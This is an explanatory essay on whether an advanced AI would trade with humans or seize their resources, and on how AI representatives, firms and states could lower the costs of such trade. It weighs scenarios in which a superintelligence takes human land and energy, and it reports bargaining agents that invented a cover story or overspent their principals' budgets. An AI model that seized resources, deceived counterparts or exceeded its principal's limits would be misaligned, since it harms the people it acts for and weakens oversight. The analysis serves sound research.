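# Intermediaries between humans and advanced AI: can AI agents, firms and states make trade feasible?

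## Why might an advanced AI find trade with humans too costly?

An intermediary is anyone or anything that deals with another party on someone's behalf. Examples include estate agents, trade unions, foreign ministries and computer programs that negotiate for their users. The person or group an intermediary acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side of the deal is the counterpart. People mostly use intermediaries when dealing directly would be slow, confusing or risky. Dealing directly with an advanced AI that was far more capable than any human and did not share human goals would probably be all three.

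An advanced AI that profits from trading with humans would have a reason to keep them alive and in business, even if it felt no goodwill toward them. But if it finds humans slow to answer, hard to instruct or likely to break their word, it might decide that the profit is not worth the trouble.

### The argument about ants

People who doubt that an advanced AI would trade with humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". They reason that humans are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to sell, and that humans could just take anything ants did have. Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks ants could do useful work for humans. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to a crack in a wall, or leave a house on request. Humans could get almost none of this by force,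 because conquering an ant colony would yield little more than dirt and crumbs.

She roughly estimates the price of hiring ants to clean a floor. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 of sugar, and she raises the wage to $5 to draw the ants away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If that means three weeks for a 1.5 kg bandicoot, the ants move about 70 g a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. So $5 a day might buy a clean floor, while light cleaning by a human costs about $35 an hour. These figures are guesses based on other guesses, but the gap is wide, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over people.

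Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. People cannot tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes ago. An AI, by contrast, can talk to people. Grace doubts that the two sides would need to share the AI's most difficult ideas, since even telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a later post, similarly suggested that humans would happily supply mosquitoes with stored blood in return for never being bitten again, if they could make the offer.

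Grace concedes, though, that AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can do things that humans cannot. People might then be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to people if ants could talk. But she adds that an AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything humans do, and in the meantime humans might keep a number of niche uses.

Several commenters on Grace's essay disputed her diagnosis that communication is the obstacle. They said ants are physically able to sweep a cafeteria, but a colony cannot hold a goal, divide up an unfamiliar task or notice that it has missed a corner. On this view, we can't communicate with ants because they can't think flexibly enough, and a superintelligence might find humans limited in the same way. One reply was to imagine a dog's intelligence controlling an ant colony. Trainers could probably teach it much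 of Grace's list of tasks, which suggests that useful trade needs only a moderate level of understanding, and humans are well past that level. The reply works best for simple, well-defined jobs. Another commenter could imagine swapping sugar for wood with clever ants but not hiring them into an organisation, where they would have to follow meetings and guess at colleagues' vague preferences.

Humans communicate with dogs and get work out of them, but seldom trade with them in any ordinary sense. Instead, humans own dogs, having bred wolves over many generations into animals that would work for a little food. Another commenter argued that even if ants could talk, kept their bargains and worked reliably, humans would trade with them only if they could not build something that did the same job with fewer resources, such as a more efficient ant. The commenter expected that a superintelligence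 would be able to replace human workers in this way. This is a more serious worry than language, because translation would not help humans sell work that the AI does not need.

### Comparative advantage, and where it stops

Economists' standard answer to that worry is David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. In his example, England needs 100 hours of labour to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal, which is better at both, needs 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If instead England makes two units of cloth and Portugal two of wine, and they swap one for one, each still consumes one unit of each good, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

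An AI that is better than humans at every task might still want to leave some tasks to them, since its own time would have better uses. This reasoning is sound but leaves out several things. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory of comparative advantage identifies which tasks humans should do to maximise joint output, but doesn't determine how much of that output they get, though people often confuse the two. Horses are often cited as a warning because their numbers in Europe have fallen by 90% since 1890.

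The countries in Ricardo's example can also refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this its central point. In the theory, trade leaves each side better off than it would be alone, so both must be free to refuse and keep what they have. If England had conquered Portugal and ordered it to make wine, the efficient division of labour would be the same, but the Portuguese might get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts Ricardo's law but denies that it makes humans the best use of the sunlight that falls on them. An AI could gain from trading with people but gain more from taking their land and energy.

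Ricardo's example also leaves out the time it takes to find a partner, haggle over the price of wine and check the barrels. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* lists such costs among its reasons for doubting that comparative advantage will keep people in work. Another is that humans would probably use scarce inputs less efficiently than AIs would.

### What a deal costs to arrange

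According to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), anyone making a market transaction has to find someone to deal with, tell them the terms on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it. Economists call the costs of these steps "transaction costs" and divide them into search, bargaining and enforcement costs. Coase argued in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), that if an exchange costs more to make than it would bring in, it does not happen, and the output that specialisation would have yielded is lost. He also thought that a large part of economic activity exists to get round these costs, and that firms do so by replacing many separate bargains with a manager's decision.

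Each part of a trade seems harder when an AI is buying from humans. The AI has to find people who can do a given task reliably, and what people say about their own abilities is a poor guide. Bargaining includes explaining the job, which may take the AI longer than doing it. One commenter compared the AI to a cook with $77 of ingredients and a toddler who offers to make dinner. The cook would have to supervise, wait, clean up and perhaps eat something inedible, so the offer may not be worth accepting even if the toddler works for free.

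Enforcing a deal is harder still, because the AI cannot tell in advance which of the people it hires would break it. If one person in a hundred would rather smash the machines than keep the bargain, the AI must guard against all hundred. Another commenter put the share who would sabotage a "leave or die" deal at between 0.1% and 20%. Nobody has measured this share, and it must depend heavily on how insulting the deal is. Humans would also have trouble checking whether a much cleverer AI was keeping its side.

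This partly resolves the disagreement between Grace and her critics. Whether humans are "able to communicate" with an AI can be a matter of degree. Explaining a job takes more effort when the job is more complex or the two minds differ more, and trade fails when that effort outweighs the value of the job.

### When an AI would trade and when it would take

Three quantities decide the matter. Let *G* be the AI's share of the gains from trade, meaning its share of the value that a deal creates before anyone pays to arrange it. Let *C* be the transaction costs that fall on the AI. Let *T* be what the AI would net by taking, that is, by getting through force, theft or fraud what it could have bought, after subtracting the costs of the attempt and of any resistance or punishment. The AI trades when

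*G* − *C* > 0 and *G* − *C* > *T*.

An exchange in the comments on Grace's essay gives an example in which the human is in the strong position. Suppose a house free of ants is worth $50 to its owner. Poison costs $20, so taking nets $30. The ants offer to leave for $1, so the deal would gain the owner $49. The owner should accept as long as finding the ants, agreeing terms and making sure they stay away costs less than $19. If it costs more, poison is the better option. Now suppose the ants believe the owner's threats. The owner can then clear the house for nothing, so *T*, the net gain from taking, rises to $50, and the deal fails even if arranging it is free.

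So lowering *C* can make a trade worthwhile only when *G* alone exceeds both zero and *T*. It doesn't help if humans have nothing to sell, or if robbing them is easy and lucrative. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the second case with a person whose resources yield a hundred cat videos a day and an AI that could use those resources far better. The AI would try to seize them even if it put its chance of success at one in fifty thousand. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade when guarantees against seizure are already in place, but it adds no protection without them. Formal models of the choice between trading and taking therefore focus on what could deter seizure, such as sanctions and competition among rival AIs.

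### The speed gap

The speed gap, or the difference in how fast the two sides of a deal think and reply, is a source of transaction costs with no close parallel in trade between humans. If an AI thought 1,000 times faster than a person, waiting an hour for a human's answer would feel like 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. A negotiation with twenty such exchanges would take more than two years of the AI's time, and waiting a week for a human committee to decide would take nineteen years. A commenter on *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI systems and humans* liked to picture AI running at ten million times human speed, at which an hour's wait would last over a thousand years.

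Such a wait matters less if the AI can do other work in the meantime. In an online discussion of comparative advantage, one participant suggested that a superintelligence might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans, and perhaps idling until they replied, than doing the job itself. European merchants traded for centuries with partners whose letters took months to arrive. They gave agents at the destination authority to act, and kept to goods and terms that would still make sense when the ship arrived. A long wait is most harmful when a deal needs many rounds of communication or when conditions change before the reply comes.

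A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* objected that thinking ten million times faster does not make an AI ten million times more capable, since it may have to act through physical processes that take as long for it as for anyone else. If a chip factory needs three months to fill an order, an hour's delay in agreeing the contract hardly matters. The speed gap between humans and AI is therefore a bigger obstacle to deals over information, software and finance than to deals over goods that take time to make or move.

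### Three stages of AI strength

The relative sizes of these quantities will change as AI grows stronger. One commenter on Grace's essay distinguished three stages, in which an AI is about as strong as a person, an organisation or a whole civilisation.

The commenter thought an AI as strong as a single person would certainly trade with useful human organisations. That seems right, because humans own the computers it runs on and the electricity that powers them, and can switch it off. It would therefore have many things to buy from humans, since it would be unlikely to succeed in taking them.

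The commenter still expected a decent amount of trade with an AI as strong as a large organisation. Such an AI can do for itself a good part of what it used to buy, so *G* shrinks. If it also thinks faster, it gives up more of its own work for each hour it spends on humans. Theft becomes feasible in some cases, but states and other organisations can still punish the AI, and if it expects to need partners in the future, it has a reason to protect its reputation.

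An AI as strong as a civilisation might soon build structures around the Sun to collect its light, and the commenter asked whether humans would then have any comparative advantage left or would just be a waste of atoms. *G* may be close to nothing while *T* includes everything people own. The commenter saw two ways trade might still matter. Humans might sell their help early, while the AI needs it, in return for a promised small share of the universe later, but this requires a way to hold the AI to its promise. Or an AI trained on human culture might want authentic human goods for their own sake, as people pay extra for a hand-woven shawl, though the commenter admitted that this could resemble a human zoo.

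An AI might become able to defeat humanity through skill in one narrow field, such as weapons, while it still needed human labour for most other things. Taking what humans have would then become attractive before trade had lost its value. The length of the middle stage also matters, and it could be months or decades. Transaction costs are most likely to decide the outcome during this stage, because humans still have things worth buying and robbing them is still dangerous, so the trouble of dealing with them may determine whether the AI trades.

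However, humans could trade through intermediaries. A person could send an AI agent that is aligned (it tries to do what that person wants) and thinks about as fast as the advanced AI. Many people could trade through a firm, which can offer one contract in place of thousands, or through a state, which can also punish theft. These intermediaries would respond faster than a lone human and be easier to hold to their word, but people would have to rely on an intermediary that may be hard to supervise.

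## How would an intermediary make such trade cheaper?

Estate agents and recruiters find partners for people and haggle on their behalf, but their fees are too high for small deals. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do the same work at very low cost. They expect AI agents to replace some human brokers and to make deals that nobody would have bothered with before. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, the economist David Rothschild adds that returns may eventually come from large numbers of tiny transactions, some worth less than a cent, which are impractical with a human involved.

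A representative is an AI agent that makes deals for a particular person or group. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines that everyone has one. He wants representatives to settle conflicts over noise, traffic and pollution that governments now settle with blanket rules. Alex Obadia (2026) sets out a similar vision for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

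### A thousand two-dollar deals

Suppose a person could make a thousand deals, each creating $2 of value for the two sides together but taking ten minutes of the person's time. If that time is worth $30 an hour, each deal costs $5 to make. Every deal would lose $3, so none would happen.

Now suppose a representative can handle a deal for $0.05. Its principal spends two hours setting it up, which costs $60, and expects its mistakes to cost $200 over the thousand deals. What remains is

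$2,000 − $50 − $60 − $200 = $1,690.

The two sides share this sum, minus the counterpart's own costs. Without mistakes the sum would be $1,890, so the scheme breaks even when errors cost an average of $1.89 a deal, over nine times the assumed 20 cents. The scheme can therefore absorb many small mistakes, but a single mistake costing $1,890 would wipe out the gains from all thousand deals. Each deal clears $1.75 after running costs and errors, so the two hours of set-up are worthwhile only for 35 deals or more.

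Krier accepts that representatives would shift some transaction costs to computing, privacy and configuration, but argues that the overall reduction is still enormous, and that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. But in this example, running the representative accounts for only $50 of the remaining $310. The other $260 comes from set-up and mistakes, which cheaper computing would not necessarily reduce.

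### Learning what the principal wants

The representative first has to learn what its principal would accept. After that, bargaining takes less effort for both sides, because the principal doesn't have to explain its preferences repeatedly and the counterpart can get quick, precise answers from the representative.

An agent can represent its principal's preferences more easily in some deals than in others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where commuting, schools, layout and many other things matter. They distinguish errors that occur because the principal can't state all their preferences from errors that occur because the agent misreads the stated ones. An agent might fill some gaps by watching what people choose. If a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, it could ask whether light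 and green space matter to them. Humans selling their labour or data to an AI would be like the house seller. Buying an unfamiliar technology from it would be more like buying a house, with the added problem that the buyer may not know what to look for.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this step in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods. Twenty goods make over a million bundles, so nobody can price them all. The researchers put a language model between each bidder and the auctioneer to ask about preferences in ordinary language. Their best design reached a nearly efficient allocation with a fifth of the questions an older method needed.

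A representative that knows its principal well holds information that a counterpart could exploit. If the counterpart learns the lowest price the principal would accept, it can offer barely more than that. Krier suggests protecting such information with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. This would keep the counterpart from reading the representative's files, but a clever counterpart might still infer the lowest price from how the representative bargains.

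### Authority to agree

The principal next gives the representative standing authority to make deals within limits. A person might let the representative rent out a computer overnight for at least $3 and commit to no more than $100 of work at a time. This mainly saves the counterpart from waiting for the principal's approval. European merchants gave their distant agents the same kind of authority for the same reason.

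Rothschild notes that a misunderstanding matters much more when an agent completes a transaction than when it only assists with a task. Shahidi and colleagues therefore want agents to learn when to act alone and when to ask the principal. But every question makes the counterpart wait again, so the agent has to ask rarely to keep most of the saving.

Setting an agent's limits too rigidly can prevent deals. Suppose a seller tells its agent not to lower the price before the third day, and a buyer tells its agent to finish by the second. The two agents may fail to reach a deal even though both principals would have been happy with a lower price.

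### Finding partners

A representative can compare thousands of possible partners and ask many of them for quotes at once, while a person would try a handful. This lowers search costs for the principal. It also lowers them for the counterpart if representatives describe their principals' abilities accurately and each one represents a real person. One operator could run thousands of fake representatives, so Shahidi and colleagues expect such markets to need digital identity checks.

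A reader commenting on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, objected that some transaction costs are useful, because people who take the trouble to overcome them show that they are able or keen. Job applications are the best-studied example. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for short online coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less. In a simulation of the earlier market without written applications, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing.

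*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website's launch of a tool that writes applications. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring an application and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' past records. The study found no change in total hiring or wages, so employers had found a substitute for the lost signal. Relying on past records may be bad for newcomers, though, and people selling to an advanced AI for the first time would all be newcomers.

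Offers that are easy to make also cause congestion. Recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open whether congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search. An advanced AI could read applications much faster than a recruiter, so the volume would probably be less of a problem for it than the loss of information.

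Some organisations now cap the number of applications a person can submit. OpenAI allows job candidates five applications in six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*. The machine-learning conference ICLR limits authors to 20 papers and newcomers to one. Each application then uses up a chance to apply elsewhere, so it carries information again. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) studies a more refined system, in which applicants rank their favourite firms and a central service turns the rankings into signals of different strengths. A representative could also attach a refundable deposit to its offer, which would show that its principal was serious without using up anyone's time.

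AI agents now have standard protocols for using tools, making payments and proving identity, but none for deciding who gets something that many of them want (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). An auction would work, but it favours the rich. Aldridge's alternative collects a few weights from each agent, such as how much its user cares about price or battery life, and matches users to products accordingly. In 100 simulated markets, it cut the share of agents that did worse than they could expect from a random draw from about 50% to 16%. However, agents can sometimes gain by misreporting their weights, and if everyone wants the same few products, no fixed assignment can beat a random draw for everyone.

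### Bargaining at machine speed

People hurry negotiations because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues note that an AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. This saves the principal the time of attending, but it saves a fast counterpart even more time. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, a representative that replied in three seconds would cut a negotiation of twenty exchanges from more than two years to about 17 hours, as the AI experiences it.

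The two sides can still bluff, however fast they bargain. Each knows its own limit but not the other's, and each can gain by pretending to be less interested than it is. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the buyer's and seller's possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it or the parties can't walk away. Suppose the buyer and seller could each value the good at anything from $0 to $1, with every amount equally likely. Even the best procedure completes a trade only when the buyer values the good at least 25 cents more than the seller does, and it loses about 16% of the possible gains.

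*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that as AI systems become more capable, this kind of strategic secrecy will probably limit them more than difficulty communicating. Representatives might remove some reasons for secrecy. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job seeker who avoids asking about maternity leave for fear of putting the employer off. If both sides committed their agents in advance to asking every permitted question, asking would reveal nothing. Each side would still have a reason to hide its price limit, however.

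### Many small principals, one offer

A counterpart may not want to hold a thousand two-dollar negotiations, even at machine speed. Another of Krier's readers objected that suppliers often have better uses for their computing than bargaining with each customer, and suggested large intermediary institutions as a remedy. If representatives make one offer on behalf of all their principals, the counterpart has one partner to find and one contract to agree, and the principals are spared the work of organising themselves. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

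Krier also proposes a "bargaining club" for homeowners facing a developer. Each member privately states the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every member receives the same price. Krier argues that this gives members a reason to be honest, since exaggerating could prevent the deal but wouldn't increase their payment.

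Most members seem to have little reason to exaggerate their minimum, but the one whose minimum sets the price does. Suppose a developer needs the agreement of 100 homeowners, of whom 99 would accept $1,000 each and the last wants $20,000. If all receive the same amount, the developer has to pay each of them $20,000, or $2 million in total, and the reluctant owner can push the price higher by exaggerating. Paying each owner only their stated minimum would reduce the total to $119,000, but then all 100 would have a reason to exaggerate.

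Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that, under mild conditions, if everyone has to agree and each person alone knows what a project is worth to them, the chance that the group approves an efficient project falls toward zero as the group grows. Krier anticipates hold-outs and suggests taxing people on the price they claim, and making coalitions that block a project pay for the losses they cause. These charges might work, but someone would need the power to collect them.

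The problem is much smaller when the counterpart doesn't need everyone. If an AI wants to hire 900 of a club's 1,000 members, the club can choose the 900 who ask for the least and pay each of them what the 901st asked for. Nobody who gets work can then raise their own pay by exaggerating. Pooling should therefore suit sales of labour or data better than deals that a single person can spoil, such as a promise that no human will attack the AI's machines.

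A club lowers *C*, the AI's transaction costs, but it also has more bargaining power than its members do separately. If it uses that power to raise the price, it lowers *G*, the AI's share of the gains from trade, and the AI may be no more willing to trade than before.

### Checking that each side delivers

Once the parties have agreed, the representative checks what the counterpart delivers and can supply evidence that its own principal has delivered, which lowers enforcement costs for both sides. Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which software holds the payment until the work arrives. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a version for authors, whose work would stay private by default while an agent controlled access to it. These methods work best for files, payments and other things that software can inspect, because qualities such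 as a carer's patience are much harder to check.

Some agreements would fail even if bargaining were free. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Workers' agents could bargain for severance pay. This would reduce the damage but not end it, because workers have no claim to the sales that rival firms lose. The firms could agree among themselves to automate less, but a coalition of seven firms out of ten would still ignore 30% of the lost demand. Cheaper negotiation also wouldn't stop members from gaining by secretly breaking the agreement, since the others couldn't observe how much each had automated.

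### When the counterpart is an advanced AI

Both accounts describe markets among humans. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude AI that surpasses humans in every respect, and Krier assumes many specialised agents under a state that can enforce their contracts. The same steps could lower the cost of dealing with an advanced AI, but the representative would need more than these accounts describe.

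The representative would need enough skill to avoid being outwitted. The $200 of errors in the thousand-deal example is based on accidental mistakes, but a cleverer counterpart would look for mistakes to exploit. If the AI found a flaw in the representative's instructions that let it claim the full $2 from every deal, it would take all $2,000 of the gains, and the principal would lose the $110 spent on set-up and running costs. The representative would also have to explain unfamiliar offers in terms its principal could judge, because limits written in advance may not cover goods that nobody had thought of.

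The parties would also need a way to enforce the deal against the AI. Krier says that if a delivery company refuses to pay a fee its agent agreed to, a court must be able to make it pay. One reader worried that someone with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system or bribe the enforcer, and an advanced AI might be better at both. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests whether self-interested AI agents cooperate under contracts they negotiate and execute themselves. Such contracts could do some of a court's work, but only if neither side can override the software that executes them.

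Even a perfect representative would do little by itself to reduce *T*, the AI's net gain from taking. It could rescue deals that would not be worthwhile with a slow human, but not deals in which the AI would gain more from theft than from its whole share of the gains from trade.

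## How much of the capability gap does an AI representative close?

The capability gap is the difference in skill between the two sides of a deal. When a person sends an AI representative to bargain with an advanced AI, the relevant gap becomes the one between the two AIs. That gap could be small or enormous, depending on which AI the person can get and how capable the other side's AI is. Several experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents bargained for people show what the person represented by the weaker agent tends to lose.

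### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents bargain over real goods, whereas most research on such bargaining uses imaginary ones. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend on one another's belongings. Its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

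Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then met to hand over the goods.

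In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. That is a big difference, since the average participant in the real market completed between five and six deals. Some of it may be displacement, because an Opus agent that buys the only bicycle on sale leaves none for a Haiku agent.

Opus also got better prices. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean. Together they imply that an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that Opus may have both bargained better and found more eager trading partners,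 though the people it represented would benefit either way.

The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what Opus got them, while 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

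The 17 to 11 split is weak evidence in either direction. With only 28 people, a split would have to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are more striking, because participants had seen the results of all four markets and could have compared prices. In ordinary trade, people see only the deal their own agent made. Losses would be even harder to spot, so an agent's supplier could more easily get away with disloyalty.

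Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, on the prices sellers got or on the prices buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from their asking prices, which they had set about $26 higher.

*Project Deal* was a small pilot in which volunteers at an AI company traded with colleagues for low stakes. Nobody was trying to trick the agents, but they still made some odd mistakes. One bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Another invented a story about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

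### Weak buyers and weak sellers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales of cars, houses and electronics between pairs of older models. Both agents knew each product's retail price, but only the seller knew its cost. The baseline was the prices that DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, reached when bargaining with itself. When weaker models replaced it as the seller, they took in 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them took in 14% less. When weaker models replaced it as the buyer, they paid between 1% and 2% more.

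An extra 2% is significant because even the strong buyer got only 6.1% off the retail price. Two of the three weak buyers got about 3%, half the discount that a better agent would have won. Knowing what the product normally cost probably limited their losses. Someone selling a new kind of work or data to an advanced AI would have no retail price to compare offers against.

Some weaker buyers paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare. This often happened after the seller asked for their budget. The buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price to match.

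A bad bargain within the principal's limits is better than no deal, but a deal outside them can leave the principal worse off. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in about 12% of cases. GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4% of cases, and o3, the best bargainer overall, in 2.7%. So a model that bargains well doesn't necessarily keep to its limits. Principals can solve part of this problem without a more capable model by using a payment system that blocks payments above a fixed amount.

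*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not otherwise afford to negotiate with individually, which multiplies systematic errors as well as gains, since an agent can repeat the same mistake in every deal. The study compares agents with the ideal bargainers of game theory to distinguish the value an agent creates, the value it concedes to the other side, and the value it destroys through delay or by accepting a losing deal.

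Prices and completed deals also don't measure everything a principal needs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal while breaching all its duties to its principal, for instance by giving away private information. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of restaurants and building contractors, found systematic biases and vulnerabilities across the models it tested.

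### What principals pass on to their agents

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found that people whose agents used the same model did not all get similar deals. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. All participants had the same goal, because their bonuses rose with the share their agents won, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

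The results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, though the agents had no information about them. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality. They also report that better models made little difference.

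This seems to conflict with *Project Deal*, where results depended on the model but not on the instructions. But Anthropic tested only the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining, while the car study let people write a whole strategy. Claude's interviews may also have reduced the effect of differences in participants' skill, since nobody had to write their own instructions. If so, a representative that asks good questions could help people who are bad at instructing machines. A direct test would have the same people both write their own instructions and be interviewed.

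### The cost of being seen as AI

Some losses have nothing to do with skill. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the group could divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and players could not see their own labels.

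In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. They were slightly less likely to be included in the final agreement (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they received when they were included. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals offered 3.3 points to the opponent labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

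Some participants read that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans. The researchers expected this to make people less likely to treat AI players worse than human ones. It made little difference, though the data can't quite rule out a modest effect. A person might therefore gain from an AI representative's skill but lose some of that gain because other people treat the representative worse than they would treat a human.

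An advanced AI may not share this prejudice, but the penalty could still matter in trade with one because people would also have to bargain among themselves. If a group sells its labour to an AI and then divides the payment, members who send agents may get less than those who bargain in person. The pooled offers that Krier proposes would have the same problem unless the members fix the division in advance.

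### How far behind would a representative be?

None of these experiments measured the fraction of the gap that a representative closes. To do that, researchers would need to have people bargain with a strong agent, first on their own and then through a weaker one. *Project Deal* had no unaided humans. The car study compared bargaining between people with bargaining between agents, and Imas's slides list bargaining between agents and humans as the next phase.

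Even a weak representative closes most of the speed gap. How much of the skill gap it closes depends on how far its model is behind the counterpart's. Anyone who can pay can rent the best publicly available model and be level with any counterpart that uses the same one. But people may not want to rent their representative from the company that built their counterpart, and might prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

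According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. That model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general capability, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

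The practical lag may be longer. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. The best open models also need expensive hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top of its index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor 23 points below. A representative running on someone's own computer would therefore be well behind the leaders, and one running on a phone would probably be further behind.

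All these figures compare public models. Laboratories train and test models before releasing them, so they usually have better models than the public can use. Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier in private. If the advanced AI on the other side of a deal were an unreleased model, even a person with the best public model would start at a disadvantage that outsiders could not easily measure.

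How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, succeeding half the time, and that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a representative 4.4 months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as its counterpart could. If progress sped up until the length doubled every month, a counterpart with the same lead could handle tasks 21 times as long as the representative could. Task length doesn't measure bargaining skill, but the example shows how a lag that is tolerable now could become severe even if it stayed at 4.4 months. A severe lag would also affect the share of influence that humans keep in the long run.

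### Who would get a good representative?

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) define the term as differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have better AI agents than others, more of them, or any at all. They argue that this differs from earlier gaps in access to technology because agents act for their users and compete directly with one another. A slow internet connection is a nuisance whatever other people have, but a mediocre negotiating agent leaves its user at a greater disadvantage when everyone else gets a better one.

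Having more agents can partly make up for having weaker ones. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited models together outperformed a stronger one, particularly when they differed in their training, tools or roles. Adding near-identical copies helps much less. A group of people might therefore do better to have several different models check an offer than to pay for a thousand copies of one. But a rich counterpart could also use many agents, and better ones.

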